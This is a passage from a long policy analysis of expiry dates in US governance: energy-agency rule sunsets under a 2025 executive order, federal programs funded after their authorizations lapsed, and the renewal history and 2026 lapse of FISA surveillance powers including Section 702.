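- After the date passes, the agency must stop enforcing the regulation and, as far as the law allows, delete it.
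- New regulations get a date at most five years away, although the White House budget director can exempt one that reduces regulation overall.

The order applies only "to the extent consistent with applicable law", and it exempts permitting systems authorized by statute. These two limits most affected what followed.

In *President Donald J. Trump Pushes the Reset Button on America’s Energy Regulations* (2025), the White House promised that rules the agencies did not extend would expire by September 30, 2026. On that day, the earliest expiry date that any of the three main energy regulators had set was still two months away.

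| Agency | Rules given expiry dates | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | 53, later cut to 52 | Expire December 5, 2026, unless extended |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Several little-used or duplicate provisions | Expire January 8, 2027, unless extended |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Aircraft impact rule | Expires April 8, 2027, unless extended |
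| Department of Energy | 28 groups of rules | Withdrawn before taking effect; identical proposal pending |

All three agencies used a direct final rule, a procedure meant for uncontroversial changes. The agency publishes the rule with an effective date and a parallel proposal. If anyone files a serious objection, the agency withdraws the disputed part and handles it through the slower process of proposal, comment and reply.

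The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate electricity and gas markets. An early draft list of FERC rules that could expire included the orders on which the modern electricity system rests, but the final list included no significant rule from the past 25 years, according to the R Street Institute's *FERC to sunset 53 regulations under Trump executive order*. Kent Chandler, a former chair of Kentucky's utility commission, called this "a sigh of relief".

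The final list in FERC's *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled Zero-Based Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* (2025) consists of rules that the commission considered outdated, seldom used or duplicative. Seventeen of the 53 rules implement sections of a gas law that Congress has repealed. One governed a transition that ended in July 2005, and another covers a type of rate filing that the commission no longer receives. The commission explained most of its choices in a sentence or two. It also added some unused rules that the order did not cover, and it dropped one of the 53 expiry dates after an objection.

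The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that most of its regulations belonged to permitting systems and were therefore exempt. Its list of rules that could expire, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule*, includes hearing procedures last used in the 1970s and others from 2004 that nobody has ever used. It also includes provisions that let the commission's top lawyer issue binding interpretations of the rules, which had happened four times by 1999 and has not happened since.

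The exception was a rule requiring companies that apply to build reactors to assess how each design would withstand an aircraft impact. The NRC withdrew the rule's expiry date in January 2026 after receiving serious objections. In April it set a new date through a separate final rule, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule*. The objections forced the commission to use a slower procedure but delayed the expiry by only three months. The commission can still extend the rule after hearing from the public.

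The Department of Energy went further than the other two, though it left out its most consequential rules. It planned one-year expiry dates for 21 groups of rules, including protections for contractors' employees, procedures for allegations of research misconduct, and guidelines for judging the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It planned five-year dates for seven other groups, on matters such as classified information and worker safety. The department omitted its nuclear safety rules because they support a system that insures contractors against the cost of a nuclear accident. It said contractors could hesitate to work for it if those rules might expire. The department wants to use expiry dates, but its reasoning contradicts Broughel's claim that they create no significant uncertainty.

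Appliance efficiency standards were also missing from the list, although the executive order named the 1987 law on them. The lawyers Lev, Hodges and Neal (2026) discuss the omission in *Why DOE Isn't Phasing Out Appliance Efficiency Regs*.

Marshall's *DOE moves to sunset 'outdated' regulations* (2026) reported critics' complaints that even this reduced plan bypassed public comment and hindered safety. An unnamed objector quoted in Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) argued that the department had barely explained its choices and that the rules would expire even if it never held the comment periods it promised. The department, which had issued the plan as an uncontroversial change, withdrew it on July 9, 2026, four days before it would have taken effect. It says it will answer the comments before issuing a final version but has given no timetable.

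The objector had identified a real gap. The department argued that setting a date does not commit it to ending any particular regulation, but its general policy was that any regulation should end as quickly as possible unless a statute requires it or it is critical to the public interest. An agency with that policy can let a rule expire by doing nothing, whereas an ordinary repeal requires it to publish a proposal, answer comments and give reasons that a court can examine. The promised comment period narrows this gap only if the agency holds it.

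Congress has no vote in this process. Jones Day points out in *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Long-Standing Texas Act* that the order creates no equivalent of the Texas sunset commission. The law firm suggests that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting initiative, might fill a similar role because agency heads have to coordinate with its team leaders. That would put the review under the president as well. The order gives the president more control over rules that earlier administrations wrote, but gives Congress no new control over the rules or the president.

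### Whether anyone can review so many rules

The main objection to expiring rules is that agencies and legislatures don't have the staff to judge thousands of them again, so they will either renew them all or lose them all. When Trump signed the order, S&P Global reported a version of this objection from Gretchen Kershaw, a former attorney at FERC and the Department of Energy. She said that people were "running away" from both agencies and that it was unclear who would carry the order out.

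A department needs far more staff to review its rules if they all expire in the same year. Early Texas reviews took an average of about 540 staff hours per agency. If a single rule needs roughly a tenth of that, or 54 hours, a department with 1,000 rules needs 54,000 hours to review them all. That is about 30 people working full-time if the rules expire in the same year, or four or five if the work is spread over seven years. If each rule needs the full 540 hours, the department needs 300 people for one year or about 43 for seven. New Jersey and Indiana rules last seven years, so the reviews need not all fall due in one year, whereas the 2025 order gave every existing rule the same single year.

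Tennessee and Utah fit the prediction of mass renewal, at least in how they voted. Idaho came close to mass deletion, but the governor's agencies immediately reinstated the rules they wanted. The federal energy agencies avoided both outcomes by exempting nearly everything important and attaching expiry dates to rules they had already judged useless. For those rules, the expiry date is little more than a repeal with a year's notice. This spared the agencies an impossible workload, but it also meant they didn't take the fresh look at old assumptions that the order was meant to bring about.

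Nolan's own remedy would increase the work, because he wants every expired rule to go through the entire rulemaking process again every five, ten or fifteen years, with a new cost-benefit analysis and comment period. This would prevent rubber-stamping if agencies had the staff for it. At agencies without enough staff, necessary rules would lapse along with the bad ones without anyone deciding that they should.

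### Review by someone other than the agency

In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes reducing the workload of reviews and having someone other than the agency make the first judgment. He would review only economically significant regulations, the small share of rules with the largest effects on the economy. A cost-benefit analysis done before a rule takes effect rests on many assumptions, and agencies seldom go back to look at the evidence available some years later.

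In Manns's plan, an independent reviewer would compare a rule's actual costs and benefits at regular intervals. If the rule did more harm than good, the agency would have to rescind it, change it, or justify it with an updated analysis. He considers giving the job to Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, to the White House office that reviews regulations, to the agencies themselves, or to a new body. He prefers each agency's inspector general, who already audits the agency from inside.

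This answers the capacity objection better than a universal deadline does. The agency would have to defend only rules that had failed a review, and an overworked office would not lose a useful rule just because a date had passed. Legislators would also get a second informed source, which Lupia and McCubbins consider one of the main conditions for learning from experts.

However, inspectors general are less independent than the plan needs. The president can remove them, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. A reviewer who could lose their job for defending an unpopular rule or criticizing a favoured one is a weak check on the administration.

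The benefits of rules against rare disasters are also hard to measure. The aircraft impact rule adds costs to every reactor application, but its benefit would appear only if an aircraft hit a reactor. A review based on what had happened so far would find costs and almost no benefit, even if the precaution was sensible. Reviewers would have to estimate the risk, which brings back the assumptions that Manns hoped experience would replace.

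Manns suggests starting with a pilot study. It could show how many staff hours a careful review of one major rule takes, and the argument about capacity depends on that figure.

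## Federal programs still funded after their authorization expired

Most federal programs keep operating with new funding each year after their authorization expires, whereas a Texas agency closes if it is not renewed by its sunset date. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes spending for Congress, counted 1,447 expired authorizations for 2026.

### Why the money continues

An agency's founding statute usually has no end date. The Treasury, for example, still operates partly under a 1789 law. In most cases, the only part that expires is a separate provision called an authorization of appropriations, which recommends funding amounts for only a few years.

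An appropriation is itself a law, so an agency may lawfully spend the money even if the authorization has expired. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) quotes the government's auditors, who say that such an appropriation "in effect, carries its own authorization". Congress can even override a law that explicitly requires authorization. A law from the early 1970s forbids the State Department to spend money that Congress has not first authorized. The Foreign Relations Authorization Act expired in 2003, according to RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2024), but Congress has kept funding the department.

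Both chambers have rules against appropriating money for purposes that no law authorizes. The House adopted its rule in 1837, after members complained that arguments over policy were delaying the funding bills. The Senate followed in 1850. Few programs then needed periodic renewal. In 1965 the president's budget director told Congress that, by his estimate, about 95 percent of programs still had long-term or indefinite authorizations at the end of the Second World War. By 1965 almost a third of the budget depended on annual renewal. To enforce its new expiry dates, Congress was now relying on a rule meant to get funding bills passed on time.

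A House member enforces the rule by raising a point of order, an objection that part of a bill breaks House rules. If the chair agrees, that part is removed from the bill. But the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, often waives such objections in advance, as it explains in *Legislating & Appropriating in the House*. The House rule also does not cover continuing resolutions.

The Senate rule is even weaker. It mainly restricts amendments that individual senators offer on the floor, and does not apply to House-passed text or the Appropriations Committee's bill. A senator can usually avoid it if the president has formally requested the money.

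Members also have a practical reason not to object. National Taxpayers Union's *Zombie Programs and a $500 Billion Oversight Failure* lists the FBI and NASA among the agencies with expired authorizations, and a successful objection could remove these agencies' funding from the bill.

### How many authorizations have expired, and how long ago

The 2026 figures come from the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026). The others come from the office's reports for 2021 through 2025. All years are fiscal years, which begin on October 1 of the previous calendar year.

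| Fiscal year | Authorizations already expired | Number that CBO could link to funding | Funding linked to them | Authorizations due to expire during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,068 | 402 | $432 billion | 119 |
| 2022 | 1,118 | 422 | $461 billion | 111 |
| 2023 | 1,108 | 428 | $510 billion | 355 |
| 2024 | 1,264 | 491 | $516 billion | 251 |
| 2025 | 1,326 | 457 | $500 billion | 304 |
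| 2026 | 1,447 | 512 | $494 billion | 308 |

The number of expired authorizations rose by about 35 percent in five years. The money linked to them stopped growing after 2024, partly because a few large laws account for most of it. In 2024, the total was $516 billion, of which $470 billion came under 24 laws. One of the largest items is medical care for veterans, whose last authorized sums were for 1998.

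CBO counts expired authorizations by legal provision, and a single program may have several. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026) reported that Congress funded 1,326 expired programs in 2025, but CBO could link money to only 457 of that year's expired authorizations. Some of the rest may have received money under different wording, while others may be defunct. CBO's analysts also merge some provisions and list others twice when they cannot tell whether they overlap. They warn that comparisons between years show only broad trends. CBO later raised its 2023 total, for example, from $510 billion to $519 billion.

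In the 2024 report, 49 percent of the expired authorizations had ended at least a decade earlier, and the oldest had ended in 1980. Nearly two-thirds of the funding for activities with expired authorizations, $320 billion, went to those whose authorizations had ended more than ten years earlier. Two years before the report, about 44 percent of expired authorizations were at least a decade out of date, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers federal agencies.

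Congress does not have a complete list of when federal programs expire. The House asked its Clerk to maintain a database of these dates, but McCumber (2024), then acting Clerk, replied that an authoritative list was hard to compile. He attached a memo in which congressional researchers explained that most agencies work under a patchwork of laws that do not match the accounts in the funding bills. Each chamber also has its own precedents on what counts as authorized, so the same item can be authorized under the Senate's precedents but not the House's.

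### The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission since 1984

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is among the oldest cases. The 1977 law that created it made its funding "subject to annual authorization", but it was last authorized in 1984, according to House Budget Committee Republicans' *Unauthorized Appropriations*. The commission has operated for more than 40 years since then. Its main powers come from permanent laws on electricity and gas, and the companies it regulates pay fees that cover its budget.

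Congress expanded FERC's powers during those years. In 1992 it let the commission order utilities to carry other companies' electricity on their lines. In 2005 it gave FERC authority over mandatory reliability standards for the grid and raised the maximum penalty for breaking its rules to $1 million a day. The Senate has also voted on each new commissioner, and companies regularly challenge FERC's decisions in court.

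However, Congress acted in response to events rather than a schedule. The 2005 changes followed the California electricity crisis of 2000–01, when traders manipulated prices, and the 2003 Northeast blackout. It is unclear from FERC's history alone whether an annual authorization would have led members to look at the agency's weak penalties earlier or would have become a routine change of date, as many renewals do.

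There is better evidence that the White House now directs agencies where Congress has stopped doing so. In *Reinvigorating congressional reauthorizations*, a memo to a House committee on modernizing Congress, Adler argues that when committees stop updating an agency's instructions, the president's budget office or the agency's own leaders take over. In 2025 Trump, not Congress, told FERC to reconsider its old rules. He also ordered independent commissions, including FERC, to submit their significant rules to the White House for review. A current authorization would not have prevented either order, but committees that regularly rewrote FERC's instructions would have been better placed to respond.

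Oversight of toxic chemicals suffered more clearly. Its authorization expired in 1983. In 1991 a court threw out most of a federal ban on asbestos, and the Environmental Protection Agency then largely gave up on banning chemicals under the same law. Congress did not rewrite the law until 2016. The problem was well known throughout those 25 years, but the expired authorization put no pressure on anyone to fix it.

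### Laws that do force Congress to act

Some expiry dates still have consequences. Aviation is the clearest case, because taxes and spending powers also expire, and an ordinary appropriation does not replace them. Federal taxes on airline tickets and fuel go into a trust fund for airports and air traffic systems, and Congress usually sets them to end on the same day as the authorization of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

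In July 2011 the House and Senate failed to agree on an extension, partly because the House wanted to cut subsidies for flights to some small airports. The government lost about $30 million a day in uncollected taxes. The FAA sent home nearly 4,000 employees, and airport construction projects stopped across the country. Air traffic controllers kept working because their salaries came from other funds. Congress passed an extension after two weeks.

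The deadline forced Congress to act, but it only passed another short extension of the Federal Aviation Administration's authorization. The previous full authorization had expired in 2007, and Congress passed more than twenty extensions before it finished a new law in 2012. Congress was late again in May 2024, when it renewed aviation law more than seven months after the old authorization had expired.

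Congress has passed a defense authorization every year since 1961. A missed year would not cut off most military spending, since the appropriation would still be valid. But the armed forces would lose the authority to pay many recruitment and retention bonuses, because the bill extends it one year at a time, and they generally could not start new buildings on bases.

*Defense Lawmaking* (Chuzi 2020) describes the division between authorizing and appropriating as a set of norms that Congress developed over time. The armed services committees have kept to those norms, which give them an annual say over the Pentagon. Other members support the defense authorization bill partly because they can attach their own proposals to it.

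In all these cases, people outside the agency would notice a lapse quickly. Construction workers would lose wages or service members would lose bonuses, and they would complain to their representatives, whereas nobody lost anything when FERC's authorization expired.

Important deadlines tend to fall together. Surface transportation programs, parts of the farm bill and several health programs all come up for renewal around December 11, 2026, when stopgap government funding also runs out. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes the most likely outcomes as one large package, another round of short extensions, or a mixture of the two. Any of these would give members of Congress little chance to vote on each renewal separately.

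### Whether expiry dates still set the agenda

In *Problem Solving and Policy Focal Points*, the political scientists Scott Adler and John Wilkerson (2013) make the strongest case that expiry dates shape what Congress does. They quote a Senate committee aide who said, "Nine out of ten times, we're occupied with expiring legislation." They found that a program's expiry was the best predictor of when Congress would make large changes to policy.

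Their explanation is that Congress has far more problems than time to address them. Most major programs expire every four to six years, on dates known well in advance. Committees, lobbyists and agencies therefore prepare proposals for the renewal and spend less effort at other times. Wilkerson adds that an expiring law does not always lead to significant reform.

The aide's remark dates from the late 1970s, when the political scientist John Kingdon collected it in interviews. In 2014 Adler and Wilkerson themselves wrote that only the most visible expiring laws, such as the farm bill and the defense authorization, still prompted Congress to act, while the rest were left "in limbo". Adler's later memo reports a long-serving aide's view that some committees have gone so long without renewing anything that members and staff hardly know how to do it.

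The CBO counts are consistent with Adler and Wilkerson's finding, because the finding is about when reform happens and the counts measure how often an authorization expires without renewal. Suppose Congress rewrites one program in five when its authorization expires, but only one in fifty in any other year. Reform would then be ten times as likely in a year of expiry, even though four out of five expiry dates would pass without it.

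The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Proposals to Address Unauthorized Appropriations Would Likely Do More Harm Than Good* offers a less alarming explanation for the lapses. The center, a research group that generally defends social programs, attributes them to a drafting habit that began around the 1930s and became common by the 1970s. Committees added recommended funding amounts with end dates to laws that would otherwise have authorized spending indefinitely. Once those dates pass, the spending becomes "unauthorized" under House and Senate rules, even though Congress never decided to end the program.

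The center is right about the legal position. But committees also used short authorizations to make themselves review agencies, and an authorization that expired more than ten years ago no longer prompts that review. Expiry dates still seem to work as a timetable for large programs with organized constituencies and for those whose lapse would hurt someone. For the hundreds of smaller programs, they have become mostly record-keeping.

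Adler wants to make expiration dates binding again. He would make it much harder to waive the rules, limit how long an agency can run on stopgap funding before it must shut down, and move some committees to annual authorizations like the one for defense. He would also pay for more professional staff, which the other changes would badly need. In 2024 the expired authorizations came from 304 laws, more than the roughly 270 laws of all kinds that Congress passed in 2023 and 2024. If agencies faced closure, Congress would probably renew their authorizations in bulk, as Tennessee and Utah do with their rules. The threat of closure would also give more power to whoever wrote the renewal bill.

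### The "unauthorized" label in 2025 and 2026

In November 2024 Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy, whom Trump had chosen to lead the Department of Government Efficiency, announced in the *Wall Street Journal* that they would target more than $500 billion a year in spending that Congress had not authorized or had never intended. The figure closely matches CBO's total for expired authorizations. Congress had approved that money in annual appropriations, so the expired authorizations gave them a political argument for cutting it but no legal power to withhold it. RealClearInvestigations cites the political scientist Sarah Binder as saying that a president cannot shut down a funded program on the grounds that its authorization has lapsed.

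One of their examples was the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal money to local radio and television stations. Its authorization expired in 1996, but Congress kept funding it for nearly three decades. In July 2025, at Trump's request, Congress canceled about $1.1 billion that it had already provided for the next two years. Although the lapsed authorization had made the corporation an easier target, its board voted to dissolve it in January 2026 because of the lost funding.

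Congress refused to do the same to many other agencies on the president's list. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Progress, but Some Obstacles Remain*, Congress rejected deep cuts to NASA for 2026 and proposals to eliminate the National Endowments for the Arts and the Humanities. It also kept funding the Legal Services Corporation, which pays for lawyers for people who cannot afford them and whose authorization expired in 1980.

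## US surveillance powers that expire

Since 2001 Congress has put expiry dates on some of the government's strongest surveillance powers. When one of these dates passes, the agency loses the power, whereas FERC lost only a recommendation about its budget. Legislators also know less about surveillance than about any other field. Anyone reviewing a pharmacy board can ask pharmacists and customers, but people under secret surveillance don't know enough to complain, and the agencies classify most of their records.

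The powers are part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which Congress passed after learning that the executive branch had spied on Americans for their political views. The act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges meet in secret and usually hear only the government's side. Under the ordinary procedure, the government must show probable cause that each target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

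### The Patriot Act deadlines before the 2013 leaks

The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, gave 16 of its provisions an expiry date at the end of 2005. In March 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. That left three powers with expiry dates, including one that dated from 2004:

- Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records with an order from the surveillance court.
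- Roving wiretaps let agents follow a target who kept changing phones.
- The "lone wolf" provision of 2004 covered suspected foreign terrorists with no known link to a group or government.

Senators had blocked the renewal in December 2005, hours after the *New York Times* reported that President Bush had ordered wiretapping without warrants. Holding out won them only modest changes. A more useful part of the new law required the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's demands for records under Section 215 and through national security letters, which need no judge's approval. This gave Congress an informed source other than the FBI, and in 2007 the inspector general reported widespread misuse of the letters.

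The same law required that records sought under Section 215 be relevant to an investigation, which many members regarded as a limit. In May 2006 the government persuaded the surveillance court that the phone records of nearly everyone in the United States were relevant, because investigators might need to search them for a terrorist's contacts. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, then collected the records in bulk under secret orders.

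Congress extended the three powers four times between December 2009 and May 2011 without changing them. The Justice Department sent classified papers about the phone program to the intelligence committees so that other members could read them before voting. In 2011 the House committee did not share its copy with other members. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon sat on the Senate committee and could not legally describe the program, but he told the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the law. In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered, "No, sir."

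These bare extensions also strengthened the government's legal position. In August 2013, a surveillance court judge reasoned that Congress had endorsed the government's interpretation of Section 215 by renewing it unchanged after receiving the papers. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2015 because Congress could hardly endorse an interpretation that many members and the public did not know about.

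### How much the deadline contributed to the 2015 reform

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents that revealed the phone program. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog inside the executive branch, then studied it. In January 2014 the board concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program and that it had not made a concrete difference to the outcome of any counterterrorism investigation.

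| Date | Public knew of the program | Expiry date close | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | No | Yes | Congress extends the powers four times, unchanged |
| July 2013 | Yes | No | House rejects a ban on spending money on bulk collection, 205–217 |
| November 2014 | Yes | Seven months away | Reform bill gets 58 votes in the Senate and needs 60 |
| June 2015 | Yes | Yes | Senate passes the USA FREEDOM Act, 67–32 |

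The July 2013 proposal was a limitation rider on the annual defense appropriation. Both it and the 2014 bill came close to passing, so the leaks were nearly enough to change the law without a deadline. For years before the leaks, the deadline had not led to any change.

On May 7, 2015, before the last vote, the appeals court that rejected the endorsement argument ruled that the phone program went beyond what Section 215 allowed. A clean extension would therefore have preserved a program of doubtful legality. However, reform had become harder to pass in the Senate, because Republicans had won control of it in the 2014 elections and their leader, Mitch McConnell, wanted to extend the powers unchanged until 2020.

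McConnell's fallback, a two-month extension, failed in the Senate 45 to 54, and Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked shorter ones. The powers lapsed at midnight on May 31. Senators who liked the existing law had to choose between the House's reform bill and losing roving wiretaps, business records orders and the phone program. Two days later the Senate passed the House bill.

The leaks determined what the reform contained, and the appeals court's ruling made the old arrangement harder to defend. The deadline mainly forced senators who disliked the reform to accept it. President Obama, who had already called for the program to end, could have stopped bulk collection without Congress by no longer asking the surveillance court to renew its orders. But a later president could have restarted it. The USA FREEDOM Act left the records with the phone companies, let the surveillance court appoint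 outside lawyers to argue against the government, and required the government to publish that court's significant opinions, at least in part.

The act also set a new expiry date, which Congress later moved to March 15, 2020. By then the NSA had shut down the smaller phone records program that replaced bulk collection. According to the oversight board, the program cost about $100 million and twice produced information that the FBI did not already have.

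Both houses passed renewal bills in 2020, but the versions differed. President Trump, angry about FBI errors in applications to wiretap a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto, and the House gave up on renewal. The three powers lapsed, except for investigations already under way, and Congress has not restored them. No majority had decided that the FBI should lose roving wiretaps, so the lapse was close to what Oh calls expiration as gridlock.

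### Section 702 and its first three renewals

Section 702 of FISA covers a much larger program. It lets the government require American phone and internet companities to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Instead, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence set out general procedures in a certification, which the surveillance court can approve for up to a year. The program had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

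When a target and an American exchange messages, the agencies collect the American's messages too. Officials can then search what was collected using the American's name, phone number or email address. Most of the argument over Section 702 concerns these searches and whether they should require a warrant, which a judge issues only on probable cause.

Section 702 grew out of a temporary law, the Protect America Act, which Congress passed in August 2007 for 180 days and let expire in February 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Congress enacted Section 702 that July, and each renewal since has set another expiry date.

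In 2012, Congress renewed Section 702 for five years and changed only its expiration date. The Senate began its debate four days before the law was due to expire, and the bill's managers argued that any amendment would send the bill back to the House and risk a lapse. The Senate rejected every amendment. One, from Senator Wyden, would have required the government to report on how many Americans' communications it had collected. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies had already told him that producing an estimate would violate Americans' privacy.

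Members knew that the court had found at least one violation of the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, because the government had allowed Wyden to say so that July. The ruling described how the NSA had collected tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year, but the government did not publish it until August 2013, eight months after the vote.

**2018.** Members of Congress had far more information by the next deadline. Snowden's documents had described the program, and the oversight board had published a detailed study of it in 2014. In April 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, and in May the government released a court opinion about improper NSA searches. In January 2018 Congress renewed the law until the end of 2023. The renewal required formal rules for searches and told the government to notify Congress before it resumed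 collecting messages that mentioned a target. It also required the FBI to get a court order before reading what it found about an American in an ordinary criminal case.

That last requirement had little effect. By the 2024 renewal, the FBI had never obtained such an order, although reviewers had found cases that called for one. The House had voted down a broader warrant rule, 183 to 233. Members still had no estimate of how many Americans' messages the program collected, because the director of national intelligence had told senators in 2017 that producing one was infeasible.

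The 2024 renewal of Section 702 followed the 2023 release of a court opinion that described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. The encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* lists racial justice protesters, people involved in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, and donors to a congressional campaign among the subjects of these searches. A House amendment to require a warrant failed on a 212–212 tie. To win over conservative Republicans, House leaders cut the renewal from five years to two. The Senate passed it shortly after the midnight deadline on April 19, 2024, according to *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

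The 2024 law banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, barred most searches aimed only at finding evidence of ordinary crimes, and required training and penalties for FBI staff. But the government also used the deadline to ask for more powers. The law added drug trafficking to the subjects on which agencies could gather intelligence. It also expanded the companies the government could compel to help beyond communications providers, to almost any service with access to the equipment that carries or stores messages. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, called this range "dizzying".

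Congress's changes followed disclosures more closely than expiration dates. It made no changes in 2012, when it had little information, and made the most in 2024, after the surveillance court's account of FBI violations became public. The court's opinions have been the most valuable independent source of information, but its judges rely heavily on the government to report its own mistakes, so they can review a program's legality without knowing whether the government has told them everything.

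### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 law was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress passed short extensions, the last until June 12. On April 29, the House voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 until April 30, 2029.

The House bill changed Section 702 as well as extending it. It required FBI lawyers, rather than supervisors, to approve searches for Americans, and the intelligence director's office to review all such searches monthly. It set criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules but did not require a warrant. The House considered the bill under a closed rule, which prevents floor amendments. The bill also barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, a separate goal of many House conservatives. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a newsletter article, gives these details and reports that the Senate voted 47 to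 52 on June 5 against taking up the bill.

The Senate vote came just after Trump picked Bill Pulte, his housing finance regulator, to be acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had used his housing post to attack Trump's perceived enemies. McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that Democrats who usually supported Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte was the pick. Before Trump chose him, negotiators had seemed to be moving toward a three-year renewal with moderate changes.

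On June 11 the House also rejected a last short extension of Section 702. The vote was 198 to 218, and the extension would have lasted three weeks, according to Locke Step's newsletter article *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. Nineteen Republicans, including several who wanted a warrant rule, and all but seven Democrats voted no. Section 702 expired the next day.

The lapse therefore happened because the Republicans who voted no objected to the program, while most Democrats objected to the man who would oversee it. Trump then said on June 17 that he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his bill on elections and voter identification. He had also paused the nomination of Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor whom he had named as permanent director on June 11. Before that, Senate Democrats had thought they were on a "glide path" to renewal, according to *Senate Democrats Aren’t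 Happy About Trump’s Spy Law Ultimatum* (Sledge, 2026).

An expiry date gives leverage to everyone whose vote or signature is needed for renewal, and they can use it on any issue. In June 2026 they used it mainly to bargain over an appointment and an elections bill.

### Why collection continued

The lapse repealed Section 702 but did not stop the surveillance. Congress provided in 2008 that any court order in force at repeal would run until it expired. The surveillance court approved a one-year certification in March 2026, so the agencies can keep collecting until March 17, 2027, and companies still have to cooperate.

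The consequences after that date are much harsher for the agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the government would generally have to go back to individual orders. Each application names or describes one target and includes a sworn statement of the facts that make the target a foreign power or its agent. If each application took ten hours, covering the 349,823 targets of 2025 would take about 3.5 million hours, or a year's work for close to 2,000 people. Many targets would not qualify, because a foreigner can have useful information without being a foreign power or its agent.

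The president might try to fill part of the gap. On June 6 the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies find other ways to collect the same information and, "if necessary," draft an executive order authorizing surveillance. Idaho's governor reinstated the state's expired rules in a similar way. But the president has less freedom than the governor had, because American companies could resist an order with no statute behind it.

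In the weeks before June 12, both parties warned members that a lapse would be disastrous. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that about 65 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on the program. A month later, neither house seemed in a hurry. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) suggests this was partly because members could see that collection had not stopped.

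Members of Congress could have known in advance that court orders could outlast the law, because the Congressional Research Service had explained this in July 2025. Exaggerating the effects of a lapse helped the agency in the earlier example, but it helps less when an independent source has already told members what a lapse would do.

### What the lapse has cost so far

Clayton, who became director of national intelligence over the summer, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications the agencies collected, according to *The Intercept*, whose report Banner and Backbone relayed. He still wanted Congress to act soon so that internet companies would not refuse to comply.

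The testimony is persuasive because the official wanted renewal and so had a strong reason to report harm. But it covers a period when the court's orders were still in force, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a lapse stopped the program. He was also describing the number of messages, which could stay the same even if the agencies lost a few important sources.

The risk that companies will resist orders has a precedent. Yahoo challenged an order under the Protect America Act, which expired while the case was before the surveillance court. In April 2008, about five months after the government first asked the court to enforce the orders, it ruled that orders issued before the expiry still bound the company. Glenn Gerstell, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, told McDaniel that the June lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk" but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress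 could remove. Goitein replied that the court now has 30 days to resolve such a challenge, that it has already reviewed the law, and that a company can face fines of $250,000 a day.

Goitein has the better argument for the months before March 2027, because the wording that preserves existing orders is clear and the 2008 court reached the same conclusion from similar language. Gerstell is right that some risk remains, since nobody has tested the point in court since the 2026 repeal. Once the orders expire, a company that refused to comply would have a much stronger case.

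### The secret ruling of March 2026

When the surveillance court approved the 2026 certification, it also criticized how the agencies searched for Americans. Their filtering tools let staff narrow a large body of messages down to particular people who had been in contact with a target. This let staff read Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that a search requires, according to a *WIRED* report that Banner and Backbone summarized. An earlier opinion, released in 2025, had already described an FBI filter of this kind.

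The ruling is still secret. In April the Republican chair and top Democrat of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to release it within 15 days, but it did not. The government also missed the September 13 deadline that the law set for publication (Baratta 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). The House approved a three-year renewal, and the Senate declined to consider it, before the public could read the court's latest criticism of the program.

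The ruling also casts doubt on the main evidence that the 2024 changes worked. The FBI counted 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The intelligence director's office called the 2025 increase slight, although it was about a third. The 2025 total was still 94 percent lower than in 2022, which supports the administration's claim that the FBI has reformed.

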